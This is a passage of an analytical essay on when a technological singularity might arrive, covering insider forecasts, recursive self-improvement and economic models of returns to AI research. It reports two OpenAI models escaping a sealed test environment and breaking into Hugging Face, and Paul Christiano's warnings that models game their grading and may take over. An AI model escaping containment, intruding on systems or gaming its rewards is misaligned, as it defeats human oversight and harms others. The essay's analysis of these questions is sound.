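In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. His evidence is that researchers already use AI to do AI research faster. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI. He adds that profits from AI pay for more data centers, and that robots may eventually build more robots.

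The post is much less dramatic than its opening. Altman says superintelligence is close, implying that nobody has built it yet. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and thinks the singularity will happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. He also made a testable prediction that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find novel insights, and the year's mathematical proofs have shown he was right.

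On a podcast released on July 25, 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group also disagreed when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed him for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Jackson said a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

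But Altman and Jackson partly disagree about what "singularity" means. Altman means that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and Jackson means that it has become independent of people, so both could be right. The drawback of Altman's usage, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, is that any new capability could count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived. It is also hard to think of any evidence that would count against that claim.

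Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, uses the word more loosely still. In January 2026 he said that we had entered the singularity, which he described as a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence (LaPresse, 2026). Two weeks later he told an audience at Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026), so he apparently thought this hadn't happened yet. In February he saw a social network where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). By late July he was again saying that we were in the singularity.

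Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, is more careful. He has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", but the date he gives is for human-level AI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expected it within two to three years. He says such an AI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a severe test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

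Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI and pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

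### Why these dates have no meaningful average

| Person | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The first greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005–2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers equal the brain | 2021 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can do an AI researcher's whole job | By the end of 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence | By about 2030 |
| Altman, 2025 and 2026 | AI has begun to speed up AI research | Already happening |
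| Musk, 2026 | AI's growth passes a point of no return | Already happening |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Christiano, 2026 | A high risk that AI takes control from people | By late 2029 |

The last four rows are about different events, so their average date, around 2028, isn't a forecast of any of them. The four statements are also compatible. AI could be speeding up research now and reach Hassabis's threshold in 2029, with a serious risk of takeover in the meantime.

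They also don't settle when the singularity will come. Hassabis's latest date for human-level AI is the same as Kurzweil's, so a person could accept it and still expect the singularity in 2045. Christiano's warning is about who ends up in control. A large number of AI systems might seize power before any of them was superintelligent, and superintelligence might arrive without a takeover. He is also describing a risk, and a high risk of something within three years isn't a prediction that it will happen by then. Of the people in the table who wrote after 2020, only Aschenbrenner estimates the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, by giving dates for both.

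### How much is insider testimony worth?

Insiders know things that the public doesn't. When Altman spoke in July 2026, OpenAI's newest public model was GPT-5.6. According to Axios, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington the following week on Astra, a stronger model that the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. The public got Astra in September, so Altman was at least several weeks ahead of the public when he spoke, and probably more.

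That is a good reason to believe insiders about the next model, but a weaker one to believe them about superintelligence, because a few months' advance knowledge helps little with a forecast of several years. Insiders may have a more useful advantage in seeing how much AI speeds up their own research, which bears directly on the gap. But outsiders can't evaluate that evidence until the companies publish it.

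One objection is that these people have a financial interest in making such claims. Musk announced the singularity as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and it accuses him of using such claims to distract from Tesla's falling sales. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it does make it weaker evidence, and if Musk would have said much the same thing whether or not it was true, his saying it should hardly change anyone's mind.

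Insiders' career choices are somewhat better evidence. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other top researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate AI research. Lilian Weng had left a company she co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. These researchers presumably believe that AI can be made to improve itself. But founding a start-up with money from Google and venture capitalists isn't much of a sacrifice, and people are often wrong about things they sincerely believe.

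The people who run these laboratories are also self-selected. Someone who thought human-level AI was a century away would have had little reason to spend a career trying to build it, so the laboratories' leaders would agree about as much even if they were all mistaken. Because they also watch the same trends and talk to one another, five of them saying that AGI is near shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

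Christiano's warning is hard to explain as a sales pitch. Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them sound powerful, and some called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt. But Christiano was not launching a product, and telling the public that AI may take over within three years invites governments to restrict the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected. Selection is still a concern, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to devote themselves to its dangers, but the belief that powerful AI is close is not confined to people who profit from it.

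## How would AI improve itself?

Goertzel and Aschenbrenner both expect a short gap because they expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI. That would create a loop in which an AI's research yields a new AI that is more capable or cheaper to run, and the new AI does more or better research than the old one. The time from one AI to the successor it helps build is the generation time. If the loop is strong enough, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

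In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of feedback already exists in chip design, where better chips have long run the software for designing better chips. They think the difference this time may be how much of the work the machines would do. As AI replaces people in more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

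### Six kinds of improvement

The simplest improvement is to run the same AI faster. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up a core calculation in today's language models by up to 32.5%.

A company can also run more copies of its AI. Every human expert has to learn the subject from scratch, but once one AI has become an expert, the company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

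Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a small example. A team of Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

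A third kind of improvement is faster training. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Gains are much smaller on code that engineers have already tuned. AlphaEvolve made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was about a twentieth of the work.

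AI can also improve the tools around a model, meaning its instructions, memory and the programs it can call. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a programming agent rewrote its own code. The system kept an archive of versions and repeatedly picked one to modify itself, tested the result and added it to the archive. After 80 rounds, the agent fixed 50% of the real software bugs on a standard test, up from 20%. The best comparable open-source agent designed by people scored 53%. A later system, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, matched the best human-designed agents on a similar test. It developed its tools with a small model, and they still worked when researchers swapped in a stronger one.

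Software is an unusually easy place for AI to improve itself. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, tests give quick automatic feedback, and the agent is itself software that it can edit. But these agents don't change the language model inside them. Even in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the model stays frozen while an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites all the code around it. Such an agent can make better use of its current model, but it can't build a better one.

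The last two kinds of improvement are in hardware. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them from the design of one of its upcoming AI chips. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. AI could also help to build more chip factories, but the examples are weak. Substrate, a chip manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of circuit printing, which is useful but far short of using robots to build a factory.

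### How fast each loop runs

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) groups such improvements into three feedback loops. It measures the room for improvement in orders of magnitude and, as Aschenbrenner does, counts better algorithms as extra computation.

| Loop | What AI would take over | Main delay in each round | Room left before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
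| Software | Research on algorithms, training data and tools | About 3 months to train a new model; much less for new tools | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip design | Research at companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC | Many months to print enough of the new chips | About 6, but only 2 with the present kind of chip |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | About 5 using energy collected on Earth |

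The figures in the last column are very rough. For software, they assume that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations, 100,000 times as many as a person's brain needs to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven are possible.

They expect AI to take over the software loop first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have records of how their own staff do it. Chip design experiments need physical equipment, and much of the field's knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside those companies. Chip production also needs good robots, which have been slow to arrive.

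The delays set a rough minimum length for the gap. The day or two that Vinge imagined would leave time only to change the tools and code around an existing model. Davidson and colleagues think such a sudden change is very unlikely, and that it would take months even under very aggressive assumptions. The delays might shrink as AI improves, for instance if better algorithms cut training time.

Goertzel's chip step, a hundredfold gain in one to two years, looks optimistic on these figures. It would require all the improvement that Davidson and colleagues think is possible with the present kind of chip. It would also have to happen within one or two rounds of production, since they estimate that making as many new chips as already exist takes about a year.

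Much therefore depends on how far software can improve without new hardware. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down, and further progress requires new chips and factories. AI far beyond human level would then arrive only after a long industrial build-up.

AI can also improve through an economic loop that doesn't require AI to do any research. Customers pay for AI, and developers spend the revenue on more computing power, which they use to build better AI that customers will pay more for. This loop is already running, but chip production limits its speed. Kurzweil's curve already allows for growing spending on computers, so the loop alone gives little reason to choose an earlier date than his.

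### Loosemore and Goertzel's argument

AI can improve AI, but that alone doesn't show the process would go very far. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that it very likely would. They assume human-level AI exists and ask what could stop it from going further.

Their one absolute requirement is that the AI be smart enough to understand its own design. An AI capable only of being a household servant would not meet it. In their account, the explosion begins when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory.

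Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, questioned this requirement in a comment printed with the 2012 book version of the paper. If people can build a human-level AI without understanding their own minds, he saw no reason the AI should have to understand itself. He added that nobody can say why a neural network makes the judgments it does. Later evidence supports him. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on by trying changes and keeping the ones that scored well, which doesn't require anyone to know how those models work. An AI needs only to be good at the research, so self-improvement could begin earlier than Loosemore and Goertzel supposed.

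They define the explosion by its size, as a rise from human-level intelligence (1H) to 100H or 1,000H. At that point, AI would make discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do now. The definition doesn't require a particular speed, so even a climb to 1,000H that took a century would be "an explosion of sorts".

This definition is very generous. A thousandfold rise is ten doublings, so a century-long climb means one doubling every ten years. At 16 months per doubling, computing power per dollar rises a thousandfold in 13 years without any help from human-level AI. Loosemore and Goertzel also consider a first AI that takes two months to double its intelligence and one that takes five years. They treat the difference as fairly minor for their purposes, but it matters a great deal for dating the singularity. At a steady pace from 2029, the first would reach 1,000H in 20 months, around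 2031, and the second in 50 years, around 2079. Someone could accept the whole paper and still think Kurzweil's gap of 16 years is too short, so the paper doesn't by itself support an early date.

Most of the paper is a reply to the futurist Anders Sandberg. After a workshop where people were surprisingly confident about how fast AI would improve itself, Sandberg asked an email list which factor would limit the speed most, and suggested seven possibilities.

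| Sandberg's factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate; availability of investment | Governments and companies would fund a working human-level AI whatever the state of the economy |
| Gathering information by experiment | Scarce scientists limit research today, and it would be a coincidence if slow experiments did too |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware |
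| Hardware needed compared with hardware available | If the first AI needs a supercomputer, there will be few copies and a slow start, but costs will fall |
| Bandwidth | Separate AIs can work on separate problems, and signals inside one AI could be much faster than in a brain |
| Delays from the speed of light | Silicon could carry signals 1,000 times as fast as neurons before this mattered |

Some of these replies have held up; investors, for example, have not held back. Loosemore and Goertzel also worried that if the first AI needed a top supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but not a million. That worry is out of date if Chan and colleagues are right about how many AI researchers one company could run. The replies about experiments and software are weaker than they look, and they matter more because the case for a large intelligence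 explosion depends on them.

### Would it be a coincidence?

Loosemore and Goertzel observe that companies complain about how scarce and expensive researchers are, not about how slow natural processes are. They conclude that a shortage of scientists limits research today. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had also reached the highest speed at which anyone can do experiments. If there were twice as many scientists, some would find quicker methods, so research must still be below that speed.

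This assumes that research has one bottleneck at a time. But laboratories choose how to divide their budgets, and a sensible manager hires researchers until one more would add no more than the same money spent on equipment. Good budgeting therefore leaves a laboratory short of both, and adding researchers without adding equipment helps less and less.

Aschenbrenner allows for this in his forecast, which is why he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make research only ten times faster. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power, as one would expect if the shortage were shifting from people to computing power.

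Loosemore and Goertzel are right that clever researchers can speed up experiments. Most AI experiments are computer runs, and a model that makes training code run 52 times as fast may speed up some of them too. But their argument shows only that experiments could go faster than they do now. A rise to 1,000H requires them to go far faster, or AI to learn far more from each one. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that thinking faster might help an AI get through the existing literature but would not give it new data, which takes real-world feedback and a lot of luck.

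### Can faster hardware always rescue it?

Loosemore and Goertzel say that if an AI's own software proves too complicated to improve, the AI can still move to hardware with a thousand times the clock speed. They fall back on this argument whenever improving the software looks difficult.

The reply holds only if someone can build such hardware. Processor clock speeds have risen very little since the mid-2000s, and chips have improved mostly by doing more calculations at once. That is ideal for running more copies of an AI, but it makes a single AI think faster only to the extent that its calculations can run side by side.

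A bigger problem is that the AI would be replacing the loop that takes months with loops that take many months or years. Loosemore and Goertzel also give hardware development as an example of research that slow experiments might hold up, since someone may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. An AI that can't improve its software could therefore make quick progress through hardware only if they are right about experiments.

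None of this makes a slow explosion unlikely, because hardware has improved for decades with only human designers, and AI designers would presumably do at least as well. But the paper doesn't establish that the explosion would take a few years rather than a few decades.

### Chalmers's more careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument so that an opponent has to say exactly where it fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

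1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

Each step in Chalmers's argument holds unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. He thought a singularity was likely enough to take very seriously, but he wasn't predicting an early one.

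For the second step, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain can't be extended far either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter. Machine learning can be extended, since researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Because today's AI comes from machine learning, this step looks stronger now than it did when he wrote.

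The third step is Good's argument, and Chalmers identified what it takes for granted. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could build. The thesis then says that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

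G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, with δ greater than 1. According to the thesis, that system can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times the human level, which grows without limit as n increases.

If the thesis fails, the process can fizzle out. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can have huge effects. Turing designed a computer, he says, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is good evidence that ability matters, but it doesn't show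 that a machine slightly better than Turing could build another that improved on it by the same proportion. A journal later published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this thesis.

Even if the thesis holds, the date depends on the size of each improvement and the time between generations, neither of which it specifies. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations. At three months each, the time it now takes to train a leading model, that is about 12 years, not far short of Kurzweil's gap. Reaching that level in three years at the same pace would require gains of about 47% per generation. Chalmers expects the later steps to go quickly because the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

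He also shows that the argument doesn't assume intelligence is a single ability. It only requires that some ability, such as programming, improves the AI's capacity to build successors with more of it. The explosion would then be in programming, and whether it spread to science, politics or anything else would depend on how closely those abilities are correlated in machines, which he regards as an open question.

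### Thinking faster and thinking better

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter develops this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He remarks that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, and asks what would happen in a society of AIs that received ever more computing power.

Whether more computing power makes AIs more intelligent depends on how they use it. If it speeds up the AIs and their virtual world equally, they notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the AIs, they have longer to think about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions, although there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. If it is used to run more AIs, no individual gets smarter. The group might get smarter,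 as an ant colony seems smarter than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

On this view, many of the gains from AlphaEvolve and Claude are gains in speed. A calculation that runs 32.5% faster gives the same answer sooner. The Darwin Gödel Machine is different, because its later versions fixed bugs that the first one couldn't.

However, more computing power can make AI more capable as well as faster. Davidson and colleagues note that the same software performs better when given more computation, either in training or while it works on a problem. If the cost of training halves, a company can therefore train a better model for the original price. Hutter accepts that many algorithms give better results with more computation, and that this blurs the line between speed and intelligence. But he adds that on realistic problems, their results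 often level off before reaching the best possible answer.

Hutter is more skeptical about software alone, writing that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. That would rule out both the software explosion that Davidson and colleagues consider and much of what Goertzel expects in his first 6 to 12 months. But Hutter offers little argument for it. Algorithms have since improved a great deal, but computing power was growing too, so we can't tell from their record what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

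Intelligence may also have a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who already plays perfectly can't improve by thinking faster. Hutter helped to develop a mathematical theory that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The theory describes a most intelligent possible agent, which needs infinite computation, so real machines could only approach it. Hutter can't rule out that people are already close to the limit, but he doubts it and sees no good argument that they are.

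A singularity might not require AI that thinks much better than people do. Loosemore and Goertzel calculate that AI working at 1,000 times human speed could fit a thousand years of science and technology into one year, even if none of its ideas were beyond a human scientist. People would find that much progress hard enough to foresee. But the calculation holds only if experiments can be done fast enough to keep up with the AI.

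## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or fades?

Better AI can do more AI research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to a claim that the first effect is at least as strong, and he supported it with examples rather than measurements. Economists have a model in which the outcome depends on a single ratio, which they have been trying to measure.

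### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much more or better thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms. He compared this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in 1942. The key number there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron released by splitting atoms. The reaction levels off if k is below 1, but if k is above 1 it keeps growing until somebody stops it.

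In Fermi's reactor, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), and output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons were released late. With the same k and no late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So knowing that k is above 1 isn't enough to predict how fast a reaction will grow, and the same is true of AI self-improvement.

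Yudkowsky considered three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that reinvested its gains would soon improve very little. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. In an explosion, k is far above 1, and an AI improves itself enormously before anyone has built a new chip factory.

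Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion partly with an argument from human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He called this version incredibly oversimplified. Even a careful version would be evidence about natural selection working on brains, and it is hard to know how much would apply to researchers working on algorithms. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as curves that evidence could count against.

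### The standard model

Most of the recent attempts start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. A is algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much computation. L is the amount of research labor. The speed of improvement is

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time partly repeat each other's work, so if λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

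growth rate of A = θ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress, though they would never stop making it. Keeping growth steady would take more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher can, and that the stock of chips it runs on stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

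dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. The additional researchers multiply it by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

The condition for acceleration is equivalent to λ/β being above 1. This ratio, called the return to research, is how many times efficiency doubles in the long run each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is exactly 1, each doubling of effort produces just enough extra AI labor for the next doubling to take the same amount of time.

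Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made much the same substitution decades ago, for AI that speeds up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He also objects to calling the result an intelligence explosion, because it is the amount of AI labor that explodes, and each AI researcher could be no cleverer than the first. He calls it an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

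In this equation, any return above 1 eventually leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this depends on using a power of A. If the rate of improvement were A log A instead, A would follow a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, which grows faster than an exponential but has no asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. For dating the singularity, how long the first several doublings take matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

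### From the threshold to a number of years

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research lasts one year, and λ is 0.6. The length of each later doubling then depends only on β.

| β | Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 6 months | 7.5 years |
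| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 115% | 3.5 years | 20 years |

A return above the threshold of 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff that lasts only months. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and a return of 1.2 achieves that only two and a half years sooner than exponential growth would. With a return of 2, the thousandfold gain still takes nearly five years, although by then progress is so fast that the asymptote is only eight months away.

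The return alone also doesn't determine the speed. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, the return is still 2, but ten doublings take 6.5 years instead of 4.7. Both effects are weaker, so the growth rate changes more slowly.

The most important assumption is the length of the first doubling, because every figure in the last two columns scales with it. By Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. He expects automated researchers to make progress ten times as fast, so the first doubling would take a little over three weeks. Ten doublings would take about three and a half months with a return of 2, under six months with a return of 1.2, and about 15 months with a return of 0.75.

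In that last case self-improvement is fading from the start, and the takeoff is still fast. A tenfold speed-up isn't an extravagant assumption within the model either. With λ at 0.6, it requires about 46 times as much research labor, and Chan and colleagues think one company could run millions of AI researchers where it now employs thousands of people. However, the model has no other inputs that could run short, and it assumes each improvement feeds back at once, while training a new AI model takes months. Its estimates of a few months are therefore too low.

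So the debate over whether the return is above 1 is a little misleading. The answer determines whether progress would keep accelerating with no new chips, but whether the gap is two years or sixteen also depends on how large the initial jump in speed is.

### Estimates of the return

If research effort L and efficiency A both grow at steady rates, the return λ/β can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is because steady growth in efficiency requires L^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A.

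*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found research productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and companies. Keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, the return by this measure was excellent. If the density of components doubled about every two years, it doubled roughly 20 times in 40 years, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times, which gives a return of nearly 5. Ideas can get much harder to find while the return stays above 1, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, and the return is above 1 as long as β is below λ.

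Their estimate for the US economy as a whole is far lower, about 0.32, and a replication gave 0.25, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* If the return for AI were 0.32, self-improvement would hardly matter. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that took one year, the tenth doubling would end about 4,900 years after the start.

The returns look much higher for software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got their best data from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. They measured effort by the number of tests, and efficiency by the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in playing strength. They estimated a return of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could easily be above it.

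They had much less data for four other fields. For each, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their 90% intervals for the return are 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, and 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. Only the last interval is entirely above 1, but the middle estimate is above 1 in all four fields. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because the data are better. Yet *GATE* (2025), its later model of an economy with AI automation, uses a default return of 1.25, citing the same research.

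More recent estimates focus on AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, found suggestive but very uncertain evidence of returns above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their figures with several others, including a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Eth and Davidson divided efficiency growth in different fields by growth in research inputs.

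| Estimate | Field | Central return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Whole US economy | 0.32 | None given here |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

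On the same assumptions as before, ten doublings would take 15 years by the chess estimate and under five by the language-model estimate. The software estimates are mostly above 1, which mildly supports the case for an early singularity. But several share data and authors, so they aren't independent.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The biggest problem is that nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from how much capability has grown beyond what additional computation would explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for everything that goes into a model. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that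 of staff gives a return of about 0.5 with the slowest of these estimates and 2.7 with the fastest.

The return could be far lower still, based on a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025). They retrained old language model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli estimates that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If only the progress behind that remaining factor would continue without more chips, the return is about 0.1.

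That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because those were the most useful ones while companies were building ever larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds. We have no record of a period when they had to, so we can't tell from the past whether they would succeed.

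Research effort is hard to measure too. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues say one could count the people working on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrower count usually grows faster, which makes the return on effort look smaller. They also found that in many cases no measure of effort fit the data much better than ignoring effort altogether, which is a problem for a method meant to estimate what effort achieves.

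Computing power for experiments causes a similar problem. If it contributes to progress and has been growing quickly, an estimate that counts only staff overstates their contribution. Tadepalli's central return of 1.07 drops to 0.8 when Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort includes computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to examine whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of their model implied that they can, but a version that accounted for the growing size of the best AI models implied that they can't.

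Finally, some of the estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The argument for a threshold at 1 depends on running more AI researchers on the same chips, so each AI must take less computing power to run. The computer-vision data measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would help more than further analysis of the old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and measure the results. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

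### Following the effect around the loop

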